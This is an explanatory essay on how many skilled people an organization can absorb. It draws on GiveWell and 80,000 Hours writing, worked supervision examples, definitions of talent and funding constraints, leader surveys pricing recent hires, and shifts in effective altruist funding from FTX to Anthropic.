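# Room for more talent: how many skilled people an organization can absorb

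## Room for more funding, and the same question about people

Charity evaluators use "room for more funding" to mean how much more money a charity could use well. "Room for more talent" applies the same idea to people and means how many more skilled people an organization could make good use of. Few writers use this phrase. Most discuss the idea as a "talent gap", "talent constraint" or "absorption", and most of the debate has taken place within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others.

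GiveWell and 80,000 Hours have done much of the arguing about these questions. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that began in 2011, advises people on how to do good with their careers, and since early 2025 it has concentrated on careers that deal with advanced AI. One of its best-known ideas is earning to give. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* defines this as taking a better-paid job than one otherwise would and donating much of the extra, typically 20 to 50 percent of the salary. Anyone choosing between earning to give and a job at a charity needs to know whether the charity could make better use of another donation or another employee. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the charity whether it would rather hire them or receive $30,000 a year.

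### What a further donation changes

In December 2009, GiveWell's *An essential question that no one is asking charities* argued that donors were failing to ask whether more funding would "lead to more of the good program(s)". Even if a charity's program works and costs little, a donation to the charity might do nothing for that program. The Aravind Eye Care System in India, for example, restores sight very cheaply, but paying patients cover the cost of the free operations, so donations go to other things, such as spectacles and free food.

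Donors need to know what the next dollar will do, but past results only show what the average dollar did. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Room for more funding* notes that averages overstate the effect of extra money whenever returns diminish. Earmarking a gift doesn't solve this problem. GiveWell explains that a charity can accept money restricted to one program and shift its unrestricted money elsewhere, which leaves the program the size it would have been without the gift.

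GiveWell's first grant applications asked charities what a significant increase in funding would make possible, but the replies were not much use. GiveWell wrote in *Some simple ways to check “room for more funding”* that charities try to tell funders what they want to hear, and "often are very bad at guessing" what that is. From late 2009 it used scenario analysis instead, in which a charity sets out what it would do at each of several levels of total unrestricted funding.

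VillageReach, which ran a health logistics project in Mozambique, was the first charity to explain its room for more funding in a way GiveWell thought ideal. According to GiveWell's *VillageReach’s answer to the “room for more funding” question*, the charity already had enough to restart its work in one of two areas. About $400,000 more would pay for both over the next year, and the remaining years of a three-year plan would take another $1.2 million. After that it would expand into further provinces at about $1 million a year. If more than $2.5 million came in within a year, GiveWell expected to suspend its recommendation, because VillageReach would have as much as it could productively use. Anyone could later check these projections against what the charity did. VillageReach had at first submitted the minimum it needed to keep going, which is what funders usually ask about, but GiveWell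 wanted to know the maximum it could absorb.

By 2012, GiveWell often asked first whether a charity had room for more funding, and its *Updated thoughts on our key criteria* called this in some ways the "primary" criterion. The amount of room varies widely. In GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019), the SCI Foundation, a deworming charity, had no identified gap, while GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor households, could have used over $450 million more than it expected to get. But more room doesn't make a charity a better use of money, and GiveWell estimated that its highest-priority gaps elsewhere were 13 to 17 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's.

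### More money than doctors

The 2009 post gave another example, in which the limit was people. Smile Train pays surgeons in poorer countries to repair cleft lips and palates, and its charts at the time implied that an operation cost $250. GiveWell's *Smile Train* (2009) divided the charity's total expenses, around $85 million, by the 90,000 to 95,000 operations it claimed for 2008, and got roughly $900 per operation. Less than half of the money went directly on surgery. Much of the rest paid for training, free materials about clefts and grants to other charities, some of which flew in surgeons from rich countries, a practice that Smile Train's charts made look wasteful.

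Smile Train could offer an operation for $250, but it also spent money on other things. The post's author had asked why in 2006 and heard that there was a "doctor shortage". Smile Train was already paying for as many of these operations as it could and had money left over, so its core program had, in GiveWell's phrase, "more money than doctors".

A donor who knew the charity well objected in the comments that more money straightforwardly meant more children helped, and fairly pointed out that training, equipment and outreach are part of the cost of surgery. But the same comment said that Haiti had no local surgeon who did clefts, which undermines the objection. Smile Train's president soon conceded to a newspaper that the need in Somalia and Haiti exceeded the supply of surgeons. GiveWell also noticed that Smile Train was trying to make large unrestricted grants to Operation Smile, a rival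 that Smile Train had accused of fabricating surgeries, which suggests that its own program could not use the money.

Still, this was an inference from accounts and remarks, without any count of idle or overworked surgeons. GiveWell (2010) said it would have been convinced by credible data on surgeons who qualified for funding but didn't get it because the money had run out. It also worried that where surgical centers are overbooked, paying for operations may change which patients get treated without increasing the total number. In April 2024, GiveWell added a note to another early post, on celebrated charities, admitting that the post's tone failed to convey how uncertain GiveWell was.

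The finding is, in any case, an old one. Smile Train's *Impact Report Spring FY24* (2024) lists 150,000 operations between January 2023 and May 2024, by a network of more than 1,500 surgeons, and over $38 million awarded in education and training grants. Money can pay to train more surgeons, but training takes years, so it could not have produced them in time to spend the 2008 surplus.

### The counterpart for people

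An organization's room for more talent is the number of additional skilled people of a given kind it could take on before the next one adds less than the money and senior staff time they require. The definition specifies the kind of person because a charity with no use for another junior researcher may badly want an accountant. It includes senior staff time because salary budgets leave that out. As with VillageReach, the number is a maximum, not how many people the organization needs to stay open.

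Arguments about talent often go wrong because people confuse four conditions, none of which implies the others. The work may be needed, as it is wherever children with clefts have no surgeon. There may be a vacancy, meaning that an employer has decided to look for someone. Suitable applicants may be scarce. And the organization may have the capacity to take someone in, which requires a person free to train the newcomer and work ready to hand over.

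Cleft surgery in Haiti was needed and, it seems, funded, but it lacked surgeons. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had nearly the opposite problem when it advertised for research analysts in 2018. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organization's aims, and that it hired five. In his view, the pool of talent was strong, but Open Philanthropy had little capacity to assess people and put them to work.

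In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a February 2026 thread on the EA Forum, a job-seeker asked how important problems could be short of people when every advertised role seemed to attract hundreds of candidates with elite credentials. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board replied that people with good credentials often lack the particular skills and background knowledge a role demands, and that more staff are difficult to manage and coordinate. The job-seeker reasonably answered that if the cause needs more people and the organizations can't absorb them, the shortage is of management, and asked why the spare money doesn't go into middle managers, onboarding and training. Technology companies hired fast during the pandemic and trained people who were imperfect fits. Whether charities could do the same depends on what makes absorbing people slow.

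### What limits intake

GiveWell's *We can’t (simply) buy capacity*, from August 2013, gives the fullest account. GiveWell had the money to hire more people and was trying to, but it was tired of explaining why it didn't just do so. According to the post, hiring generally means giving up some staff capacity now to get more later, and the payoff is hard to forecast.

The difficulty starts before anyone applies. Much of GiveWell's work was new and kept changing, and it could rarely hand over a type of work until its senior staff had done a fair amount of it themselves. Before then, they could not say what a good result looked like, train anyone to produce it, or tell whether a newcomer had succeeded. Sometimes GiveWell was short of suitable assignments. Open Philanthropy had the same problem five years later. It wanted analysts to evaluate its past grants but had not worked out how to do that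 itself, so it had no finished examples to show them.

GiveWell found that résumés and interviews of an hour or two had "extremely poor predictive value" in selecting staff. Some of its outstanding hires had looked borderline at first, and some apparent stars were a poor fit. It came to rely on referrals from people it trusted and on trial periods, both of which take staff time. Open Philanthropy put its applicants through a résumé screen, three remote work tests, an interview and, for twelve of them, a three-month trial in person. Even so, Muehlhauser wrote that in most cases it had no good idea who would fit until about two months into the trial.

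New employees save time only once others can rely on their work. GiveWell had significant problems when it used people's work without first checking it closely, and learned to put a lot of effort into training and evaluation at the start, with regular reviews afterwards. Some hires and trial hires took up more senior staff time than they saved. The successful ones saved many times the time spent on them, but GiveWell could not tell in advance who would succeed. It would also be unfair to dismiss someone after two weeks if they had left a job or moved house to join.

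How hard GiveWell recruited depended on how much money it expected to have over the next several years. Six to twelve months or more could pass between starting to look for someone and that person's first day, and GiveWell hoped people would then stay for several years. A donation likely to repeat was therefore worth far more to it than one of the same size that might not. One reader asked whether higher salaries would have helped. GiveWell thought the people who suited it cared about its mission and would accept much less than they could earn elsewhere, provided the pay was comfortable. A better salary might attract a better applicant, but someone would still have to train the person.

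GiveWell offered little hard evidence for any of this because it couldn't discuss individual employees, and it told readers to ask people they knew at startups. The head of another research institution with a similar budget commented that all of it rang true. This is thin support, but Open Philanthropy's experience, which Muehlhauser described in much more detail, closely fits GiveWell's account. The two organizations worked closely together and shared some of their hiring tests, so their accounts are not fully independent.

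GiveWell also reported far less trouble buying bookkeeping and simple web development from contractors. Money does buy capacity for this kind of work. Many other organizations need it too, so a client can tell from a résumé whether someone can do it, and the client can recognize a correct set of books or a functioning page. Research was at the other extreme, and communications was closer to research than one might expect, because professionals helped but good output still took a lot of GiveWell's own time. GiveWell had also considered outsourcing recruitment and management, but the people it consulted thought this would go badly because a manager has to know the work well enough to judge it.

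That partly answers the job-seeker of 2026. An organization can spend money on managers, but if its work is unusual, it must develop most of them from its own staff, through the same slow process.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours gave further reasons why organizations that put very high prices on their recent hires were not hiring faster. Y Combinator, the startup program it attended in 2015, had advised it to hire slowly. A group of under thirty people that caps its growth rate has, in effect, a fixed number of "hiring slots" a year, so a slightly better candidate can be very valuable, and good applicants outside the top few still get turned away. Trust also grows slowly. Many organizations won't give even a very able newcomer high-stakes work without long mentoring, because inexperience alone can cause a serious mistake. One bad hire who demoralizes a team can undo the work of several good ones,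 so managers may reasonably hold back even when they would gain on average from faster hiring.

### A worked example

The limit is easier to see with invented figures. Suppose a junior researcher produces 25 useful hours of work a week and takes up 6 hours of a senior colleague's time. A senior hour is worth more than a junior one, and its value rises with each junior the senior takes on, because the first displaces the senior's least important tasks and each later one displaces something more important. Say a senior hour is worth 3 junior hours for the first junior, 4 for the second and 5 for the third.

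| Junior under one senior | Useful hours a week | Cost of supervision, in junior hours | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 6 × 3 = 18 | +7 |
| Second | 25 | 6 × 4 = 24 | +1 |
| Third | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 | −5 |

In the table, each senior has room for two juniors, so an organization with six seniors has room for at most twelve. Doubling its budget doesn't raise that limit, but hiring someone who can supervise adds two places. The table leaves out salaries, so an organization short of money may have room for fewer than twelve.

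An organization that looks at averages could easily miss this. Three juniors under one senior still produce a net gain of 3 hours, so the arrangement appears worthwhile, but two juniors would produce a net gain of 8 hours.

Money can raise the limit indirectly by paying for better guides and training materials. If these cut supervision from 6 hours to 4, supervising the third junior takes time worth 20 junior hours, and the hire becomes worthwhile, with a net gain of 5. This was roughly Open Philanthropy's plan after 2018, though Muehlhauser warned that finishing such materials could take years.

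The table also describes a single week, whereas GiveWell argued that hiring is an investment. Suppose the third junior loses the organization 5 hours a week for a fifty-week year, or 250 hours, and then becomes a supervisor with two juniors, who bring a net gain of 8 hours a week. The organization recovers the loss in about 31 weeks. If only one such junior in four becomes a supervisor, and the other three leave at the end of the year, recovering the hours lost on all four takes about 125 weeks. So how many people an organization can absorb depends partly on how long it can wait, and on how well it can guess which juniors will one day be able to supervise.

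## What it means to be short of talent rather than money

Effective altruists call an organization "talent constrained" if a lack of suitable people holds it back more than a lack of money does, and "funding constrained" if the reverse is true. EA Forum's *Talent vs. funding constraints* explains the terms with two invented organizations, each with ten staff. Organization A has $5 million a year but has found no one suitable to hire after a year of trying. Organization B has under $1 million, which only just covers its costs, so it can't afford to hire the several suitable people who have approached it.

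Effective Altruism Concepts' *talent constraints vs funding constraints* treats the two constraints as ends of a spectrum, but some organizations don't fit on it. Suppose Organization C has A's money and B's applicants, but nobody free to train or manage them. Whether C is short of talent depends on the definition, and people use at least four.

### Four definitions

A 2014 definition calls an organization talent constrained if it would give up a lot of extra money, enough to pay several people at its current salaries, to hire one star. In 2015 Benjamin Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours, proposed a different test in the organization's article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. Under this test, a cause is short of a particular talent when one more paid worker who has it would achieve much more than a donation the size of that worker's salary.

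By November 2018, 80,000 Hours was sometimes using a third definition, according to its post *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*. Under this definition, an organization is talent constrained if people who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. A commenter on the post found this confusing and offered a simpler definition: an organization is talent constrained if it can't easily hire the people it needs "despite offering competitive compensation".

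| Test for "talent constrained" | A: money, no suitable applicants | B: applicants, no money | C: money and applicants, no managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would give up several salaries' worth of money for a star | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| A worker with skill X adds much more than the salary would | Yes | No | Yes for managers, no for the applicants |
| A suitable person does more in the job than by earning to give | Yes | Depends on what the person could earn | Yes |
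| Can't hire the people it needs at competitive pay | Yes, if its pay is competitive | No | Yes for managers, if it has tried to hire them; no for the applicants |

Organization B shows a weakness in two of these tests. It might be willing to give up a future grant to get a star, yet have no cash for the salary, so the 2014 test can label an organization talent constrained when it is short of money. The result of the earning-to-give test depends on the candidate. Someone who could donate $150,000 a year would more than cover the salary of one of the people B can't afford, but a candidate who could donate only $20,000 might do more in the job, if B could find the salary. 80,000 Hours admitted a version of this problem in a footnote. The test would rate an organization that needs a community organizer as more talent constrained than one that needs a chief operating officer, just because organizers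 could earn less elsewhere, even if the two hires were worth the same.

The same two tests misclassify Organization C. C already has money it can't use, so a further donation is worth almost nothing to it, and nearly any successful hire looks better. C therefore counts as talent constrained under both tests, and a reader might conclude that it needs more applicants, even though it can't take on the ones it has.

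Todd's 2015 definition does better because it specifies the skill. Another applicant or money for another salary would add little to C, but a manager would add a great deal. The definition still needs careful reading, because if extra money adds nothing, even a trivial contribution from a new worker is "much more" in proportion. The commenter's definition also works if it specifies which people C needs, and it has the advantage of taking pay into account. But it doesn't settle even Organization A's case, because the EA Forum's description leaves out the salary on offer.

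Arden Koehler put it to Todd on the organization's podcast that a lack of managers is simply a lack of talent (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*). Todd agreed, but said that it was a shortage of a very particular type of person. Calling this a lack of talent seems literally correct to me, but a new graduate who hears "talent constrained" will not take it to mean "short of experienced managers".

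### Todd's case for people over money

Todd's 2015 article argued that effective altruists paid too much attention to money. He began with the movement's founders, who had asked how to spend money well, so they looked for places that lacked it and found them. A recent post had argued that 50 to 80 percent of the community should earn to give in the long run, largely because the Against Malaria Foundation needs only a couple of staff but can spend millions. Todd replied that GiveWell had picked that charity because it could use money. If the post had used GiveWell itself as the example, the same reasoning would have implied that most people should do direct work.

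His next premise was that this habit hid fields where people matter more than donations. A philanthropist can't easily buy better relations between America and China, but a young person can join the foreign service and work on them. Civil servants often oversee budgets of tens of millions of dollars, so a slightly better one may do a lot of good without any donation.

Todd then argued that most causes the movement already supported were also shorter of people than of money. In AI safety, two academic institutes had raised large grants but might not be able to fill their posts. He and his colleagues had also asked four biomedical professors how much money a year they would give up for an outstanding researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two were in the millions. He made exceptions for campaigns against factory farming, which had keen volunteers but no money to hire them, and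 for cash transfers to the very poor.

He expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years. Open Philanthropy planned to increase its grants from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions, and he estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in a couple of years. No comparable increase in the supply of people was coming.

He thought money would remain easier to find in the longer run, because any donor's money will do, whereas trust takes years to build. He added in a footnote that donors can check whether a charity has handed out malaria nets, but can hardly check from day to day whether research on a vague question is going well. They therefore have to rely on people who share their values, and once those people all have jobs, more money buys much less.

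Todd also gave three arguments against his own view. Anyone can help fill a funding gap, but only a few people have the skills to fill a talent gap. Donors can add money to a standard program and measure the result in a randomized trial, which is rarely possible with people. And someone who is "30% altruistic" can give away 30 percent of their income, but can't easily give 30 percent of their career. He accepted that these were good reasons for the movement to have started with money, but thought it was time to move on.

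The evidence for all this was thin, since it came mostly from conversations with leaders and included only four professors. Todd's forecasts were partly right. According to figures he published for 80,000 Hours in 2021, Open Philanthropy was giving $200 million to $300 million a year by 2017, as he had predicted. But GiveWell's other donors only doubled their giving between 2015 and 2019, from about $40 million to $80 million a year, and he believed that several other groups of donors had somewhat more than doubled theirs in five years, far short of the tenfold growth he had forecast.

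### Why not pay more?

If a hire is worth several salaries, an employer ought to be willing to pay several salaries. People were already raising this objection in 2014 and offering five possible explanations, some of which undermine the claim that talent is scarce.

The organization would rather have the star than a large future donation, but it may not have the cash to bid now. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* includes the objection that an organization too poor to raise its salaries is funding constrained, and this is true of Organization B.

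Alternatively, the people may not exist. But a lack of star applicants is weak evidence of this unless the advertisement offered a star's salary, because stars can see what an organization pays and may never apply. If nobody anywhere fits the description, the employer wants someone it can't have, although society might still benefit from training more such people.

The other explanations concern pay itself. An employer may want people who care enough about the work to accept less, which is plausible for a charity. It may fear that large differences in pay will damage morale. Its funders may dislike high salaries, as donors might if a small charity paid its chief executive $300,000. Universities often have fixed pay scales.

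80,000 Hours gave a similar reply in 2018 and added a calculation. Suppose ten people earn the same salary, and the organization raises everyone's pay by 10 percent to attract one more. Its payroll rises from 10 old salaries to 11 × 1.1 = 12.1, so the newcomer costs 2.1 old salaries. 80,000 Hours also mentioned the cost of searching and training, the risk of attracting people for the wrong reasons, and bad publicity.

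Fairness to existing staff can be a good reason not to raise pay, but only where the staff is large or the necessary raise is steep. If an organization with ten staff must raise everyone's pay by 10 percent to hire one more person, the newcomer in effect costs 2.1 old salaries, which is still worth paying if the organization values the hire at five. With a hundred staff, the same raise brings the cost to 11.1 old salaries, and with ten staff a 50 percent raise brings it to 6.5. 80,000 Hours concluded that an organization struggling to fill a role should seriously consider paying more for it.

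In the comments, one reader said smaller organizations suffer when job-seekers treat the starting salaries at large ones as a baseline. 80,000 Hours replied that it had worried about this but had not let it affect the salaries it paid. Another reader pointed out that if organizations tacitly agreed to hold salaries down, they might find it harder to recruit and keep people.

Nobody seems to have had the figures to settle this. The commenter who proposed the competitive-pay definition had written a longer post on the labor market. According to Giving Compass's summary of that post, there was little hard data on how pay at effective altruist organizations compared with what candidates could earn elsewhere. The commenter proposed a survey to find out.

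### From talent to particular skills

In a 2018 article, 80,000 Hours listed nine misconceptions about talent gaps, accepted some of the blame for them, and said it would try to replace the term "talent constraints" with something more specific. Fields usually lack people with particular skills rather than talented people in general. Work on AI, for instance, needed machine-learning researchers who understood safety, people who could run a nonprofit with fewer than fifty staff, and policy experts qualified for influential government posts.

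A talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily help, since posts are often hard to fill because their requirements are narrow. A job-seeker might take "short of talent" to mean largely the opposite. 80,000 Hours noted that employers typically accept 1 to 10 percent of applicants, so even one three times as keen to hire as the average would accept only 3 to 30 percent.

The article also argued that an organization can be short of both money and people, or of neither, although having more money tends to make hiring the main difficulty. 80,000 Hours imagined an organization with a simple model that could expand with little management but needed expensive staff with a rare skill. It would need more money and would also struggle to find people to hire. Several organizations in the 80,000 Hours survey of 2018 said that they were short of neither. Management, coordination or a lack of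 good plans may have limited them instead, as with Organization C. Wildeford (2024), in *Eight Fundamental Constraints for Growing a Research Organization*, listed eight possible constraints, the first of which is having enough important work to do.

### Careers with room for many people

A person whom small nonprofits can't absorb may still be useful elsewhere. *High absorbency career paths* defines a career's "absorbency" as the number of people it can take, and gives the example of a hundred people choosing between two careers. The first has two places, and each person in it does one unit of good. The second has a hundred places, but each person in it does only half a unit. If all hundred apply to the first career and the 98 who are rejected take jobs that do no good, the total is 2 units. If everyone goes straight into the second career, the total is 50. The best arrangement, with two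 people in the first career and 98 in the second, yields 51.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption that rejected applicants give up. If they took the larger career instead, everyone could apply for the scarce places first and the total would still be 51, apart from the time spent applying. The post says rejection often discourages people, which is plausible, but it gives no figures.

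One commenter asked whether absorbency was just another name for how fast returns diminish. Suppose the first person in one career adds 1,000 units of value and each later person adds 10 fewer than the one before, while the first person in another career adds 200 and each later person adds 1 fewer. The first eighty people would each add more value in the first career, and the eighty-first would add 200 units in either. This applies the reasoning behind room for more talent to a whole career.

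The post lists charity founding, effective altruist organizations and AI safety research as careers with few places, and policy, business founding and earning to give as careers with many. 80,000 Hours had similarly said in 2018 that academia, policy and relevant companies could take far more people than effective altruist nonprofits. Todd said in 2020 that many hundreds or even thousands of people could go into government and policy. These institutions already have salaries and managers, so newcomers don't take up supervision time at a small charity. But Todd admitted that people in such jobs often have to work more independently, without colleagues who share their aims.

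### How the balance has shifted

Judgments about whether money or people are scarcer have changed several times. Todd told Koehler and colleagues that in 2012 effective altruists had very little money, and that he and his colleagues at 80,000 Hours earned about £15,000 a year. By 2015 large donors had arrived, and he thought people were scarcer. By 2020 he thought the number of interested people had partly caught up with the money, and the main shortages were of specialist skills and of organizations able to select, train and manage newcomers. Effective altruism had no equivalent of Teach First, which places graduates in British schools and could take on large numbers of them each year.

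A year later he changed his mind again. For 80,000 Hours in 2021, he estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, up from about $10 billion in 2015. The movement had about 7,400 active members, and their number had lately grown by 10 to 20 percent a year, which was slower than the 30 percent he had guessed in 2020. To show how the surplus of money had grown, he used some figures that he called "semi-made-up":

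| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| People | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30 percent of them at $100,000 each | $75 million a year | $225 million a year |
| Income from the money at 2 percent | $200 million a year | $1,000 million a year |
| Surplus | $125 million a year | $775 million a year |

The table overstates how much money would lie idle because it leaves out everything donors buy besides members' labor, such as malaria nets. It also doesn't imply that jobs were plentiful. The movement as a whole resembled Organization C. Todd estimated from a count of job advertisements that the main problem areas offered about 240 suitable posts a year, while about 1,000 members were early in their careers and looking for such work.

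More than a third of the committed money belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Todd warned that its value could easily fall by 80 percent, and that a crash would shift the balance back toward plentiful people and scarce money. FTX collapsed in November 2022. Taking a third off the $50 billion in his table would still leave a surplus of about $440 million a year, though a much smaller one. Employers did not run short of applicants afterwards. In July 2025, *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* argued for revisiting the label and predicted that any new vacancy would fill the inbox "by lunch", though it offered this as a single observation.

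Expectations of funding have since risen again, mainly because of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. In December 2025, *The funding conversation we left unfinished* compared the mood with the months before FTX failed. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that by early 2026 all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged 80 percent of their wealth. *Preparing for a Flush Future* advises people to move into direct work now so that they have the experience to fill the jobs that new money creates.

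Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the co-founders' pledge at $112 billion at that valuation, more than twice Todd's 2021 estimate for the whole movement. Much of it may go to other causes, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After FTX's collapse, charities have reason not to spend the money before they receive it.

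Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Some organizations are preparing to absorb it anyway. GiveDirectly, long the standard example of a charity that needs only money, has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. One was the supply of mobile phones, which recipients need to receive their transfers, so this year it secured investment to stockpile them.

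## What leaders said a hire was worth, and what the figures show

Much of the case that effective altruist organizations lacked people more than money came from surveys of their leaders. Most respondents were guests at the EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting held since 2016 by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences. According to EA Forum's *Meta Coordination Forum*, CEA renamed the meeting the Coordination Forum in 2020 and the Meta Coordination Forum in 2022. Early forums included people who worked directly on problems such as AI or animal welfare, but CEA's *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023) describes a successor event for people in "meta" work, which means building and steering the movement itself. Surveys from different years therefore reached somewhat different groups.

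### Prices for recent hires

80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people in August 2017 and 37 in June 2018. They came from about twenty organizations, including GiveWell and several AI research groups. Five of the 2017 respondents were from Open Philanthropy, and three respondents in each survey were 80,000 Hours' own staff.

For *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 80,000 Hours asked leaders to think of a typical recent hire, junior or senior, and name the payment that would exactly make up for losing that person for three years, during which no other employer could hire them either. The wording was slightly different for its *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), which asked leaders to imagine that the person had not been available to hire for a further three years. Between 23 and 27 people answered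 each question.

| Price of a recent hire | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior, 10th percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 |
| Senior, median | $1 million | $3 million |
| Senior, 90th percentile | $19 million | $20 million |
| Junior, 10th percentile | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Junior, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior, 90th percentile | $1 million | $3.2 million |

The senior hires were typically directors or chief executives, and the junior ones were research assistants, events organizers, web developers and the like. Averages are a poor guide to these answers because a single extreme answer can distort them. In 2017 the average price of a senior hire was $7.6 million, but it falls to $3.6 million without one answer, which implies that this answer was roughly $100 million.

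80,000 Hours thought the 2018 answers were similar enough to the 2017 answers to make both more credible. That seems generous, because the median value for a senior hire had tripled, many of the same organizations took part both times, and some leaders may have read the 2017 results before answering in 2018.

Leaders also rated how constrained their organizations were, on a scale from 0 to 4. In 2018 the averages were 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding, although many organizations reported no heavy constraint of either kind. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked how much more good an organization would do over three years with twice the money, or with twice as many applicants of the same quality. The median answers were 28 percent more with the money and 40 percent more with the applicants. The expected gain was again larger from people than from money, but by a much smaller margin than the prices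 leaders put on a hire suggest.

### High prices and slow hiring

If losing a junior employee does $450,000 worth of damage, an organization should hire junior employees as fast as it can find them. Critics pointed out that these organizations weren't doing this. Together they had hired roughly 30 to 50 people in the previous year, and they were turning away applicants who looked qualified.

80,000 Hours replied in October 2018 that leaders had valued their hires in hindsight, thinking of people they had already found, trained and come to trust. An organization can expect less value from a hire it hasn't begun searching for, because the search takes senior staff time and the person may not work out. The person who wrote the survey question had chosen hindsight because leaders could judge a current employee more reliably than a future one. He later thought this was probably a mistake, since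 most readers didn't realize how much the two values could differ.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a search uses $100,000 of senior staff time and a failed hire costs another $100,000. If half of junior hires succeed and each success is worth $450,000, the expected value of a search is $225,000 − $50,000 − $100,000 = $75,000. If only a third succeed, it is about −$17,000, and the organization shouldn't start looking. So a leader could honestly value a junior employee highly and still be in no hurry to find another.

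The same reasoning doesn't explain slow senior hiring, where a hire is valued at $3 million. Even if only one in ten succeeded, the expected value of a hire would be $300,000 − $90,000 − $100,000 = $110,000. The right people may be very rare, a bad director may do far more than $100,000 of damage, or the $3 million figure may be wrong.

### Which figure applies to a job offer

80,000 Hours had written that the prices were most relevant to someone deciding whether to accept an offer from one of these organizations or earn to give. A commenter who had worked in recruiting objected that this person should use the value of a hire as estimated in advance. An employer making an offer has finished the selection process, but it still has to train the person and risk a poor fit, neither of which comes with a donation.

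80,000 Hours partly agreed. It added a note that the figures would be inflated even for someone with an offer, and guessed that the employer had already incurred about half the costs of hiring by then. But it also argued that a donation meant to pay for another employee brings the same costs, so they should cancel out. The commenter answered that organizations already growing as fast as they dared would spend extra money on other things, such as higher salaries, grants to others or advertising.

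They then argued about management time. The commenter gave the example of a new employee who produces $1 million of value but is supervised by senior staff who could have produced $950,000 in the same hours. The commenter said that this employee adds only $50,000, and that someone who could donate more than that should not take the job. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted that a job-seeker should use a lower figure than the survey's, but he believed that leaders had already allowed for day-to-day management in their answers. He would subtract only the time spent on hiring. If a month of senior time is worth five months of junior time, one month of hiring takes 5/36, or 14 percent, off the value of a junior employee who stays three years. That reduces $450,000 to about $387,000.

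The two did not settle the matter, but the commenter had the better case. When it published the results, 80,000 Hours had admitted that it didn't get leaders to consider what else their staff could have achieved with their time. Some leaders may have done so anyway, but nobody knows how many.

### Second thoughts about the numbers

In May 2019, 80,000 Hours told job-seekers, funders and employers not to rely on the precise figures. Its *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) explains that most leaders had spent only a couple of minutes on their answers, and that mistakes were probably making the figures too high. It is easy to picture losing a colleague, but harder to picture how the team would adapt or how it might use a few million dollars.

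80,000 Hours argued that the prices were possible, using GiveWell as an example. GiveWell had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities. Suppose a new researcher made those donations 2 percent more effective. Over three years this would be worth $6 million. Subtracting $3 million for management, a deliberately high figure, and $300,000 for salary would leave $2.7 million. But if the improvement were 1 percent, the same calculation would give a loss of $300,000, and a leader with two minutes to answer can't tell a 1 percent improvement from a 2 percent one.

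Some organizations may also have named high prices because they could raise money whenever they wanted it. Like the invented Organization C, they would have little use for a further donation, and a donor could give elsewhere. 80,000 Hours noted that their prices would then mostly reflect how little they valued extra money.

The third explanation was that the best candidate may be far better than the next. 80,000 Hours imagined three candidates who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, each needing $100,000 of a manager's time. After subtracting that time, they are worth $50,000, $10,000 and nothing, so the best is worth five times as much as the runner-up. But if the best candidate declines and the runner-up takes the job, the organization loses $40,000 a year, just as it would if management cost nothing, so the ratio is not much help to the candidate. Leaders in 2017 and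 2018 did not have to consider replaceability, the extent to which someone nearly as good would do the job instead.

80,000 Hours drafted a better question, in which a genie offers a leader a choice between an applicant and a sum of money for whichever organizations the leader chooses. The applicant is better than the next-best one by as much as the leader's last hire seemed to be during selection. This question would have measured a hire's value in advance, accounted for the runner-up and let the money go where it was useful.

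The next survey left out the genie, and its published results included no prices. CEA and 80,000 Hours sent it to 56 people in the summer of 2019, and 33 replied. Ratings of talent and funding constraints had changed very little. The lowest rating on the talent scale, for no shortage, included organizations that could have hired many outstanding candidates if they had had the capacity to absorb them. When leaders could name other constraints, they mentioned management and the capacity to bring in new people far more than anything else. One wrote that learning to do new types of work, and training people to do it, held the organization back much more than the supply of good candidates.

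### First choice, second choice and an empty post

Leaders put prices on hires again at the 2024 forum. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, ran a survey with CEA and 80,000 Hours and got answers from 25 of the 39 guests (Solar, 2024, *Meta Coordination Forum 2024*). The three organizations asked how much money a leader would need, in a typical hiring round, to be indifferent to the post staying empty, and how much to be indifferent to hiring the second-choice applicant instead of the first.

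| Average answer, 2024 | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| A hire rather than an empty post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| The first choice rather than the second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Second row as a share of the first | 33% | 31% |

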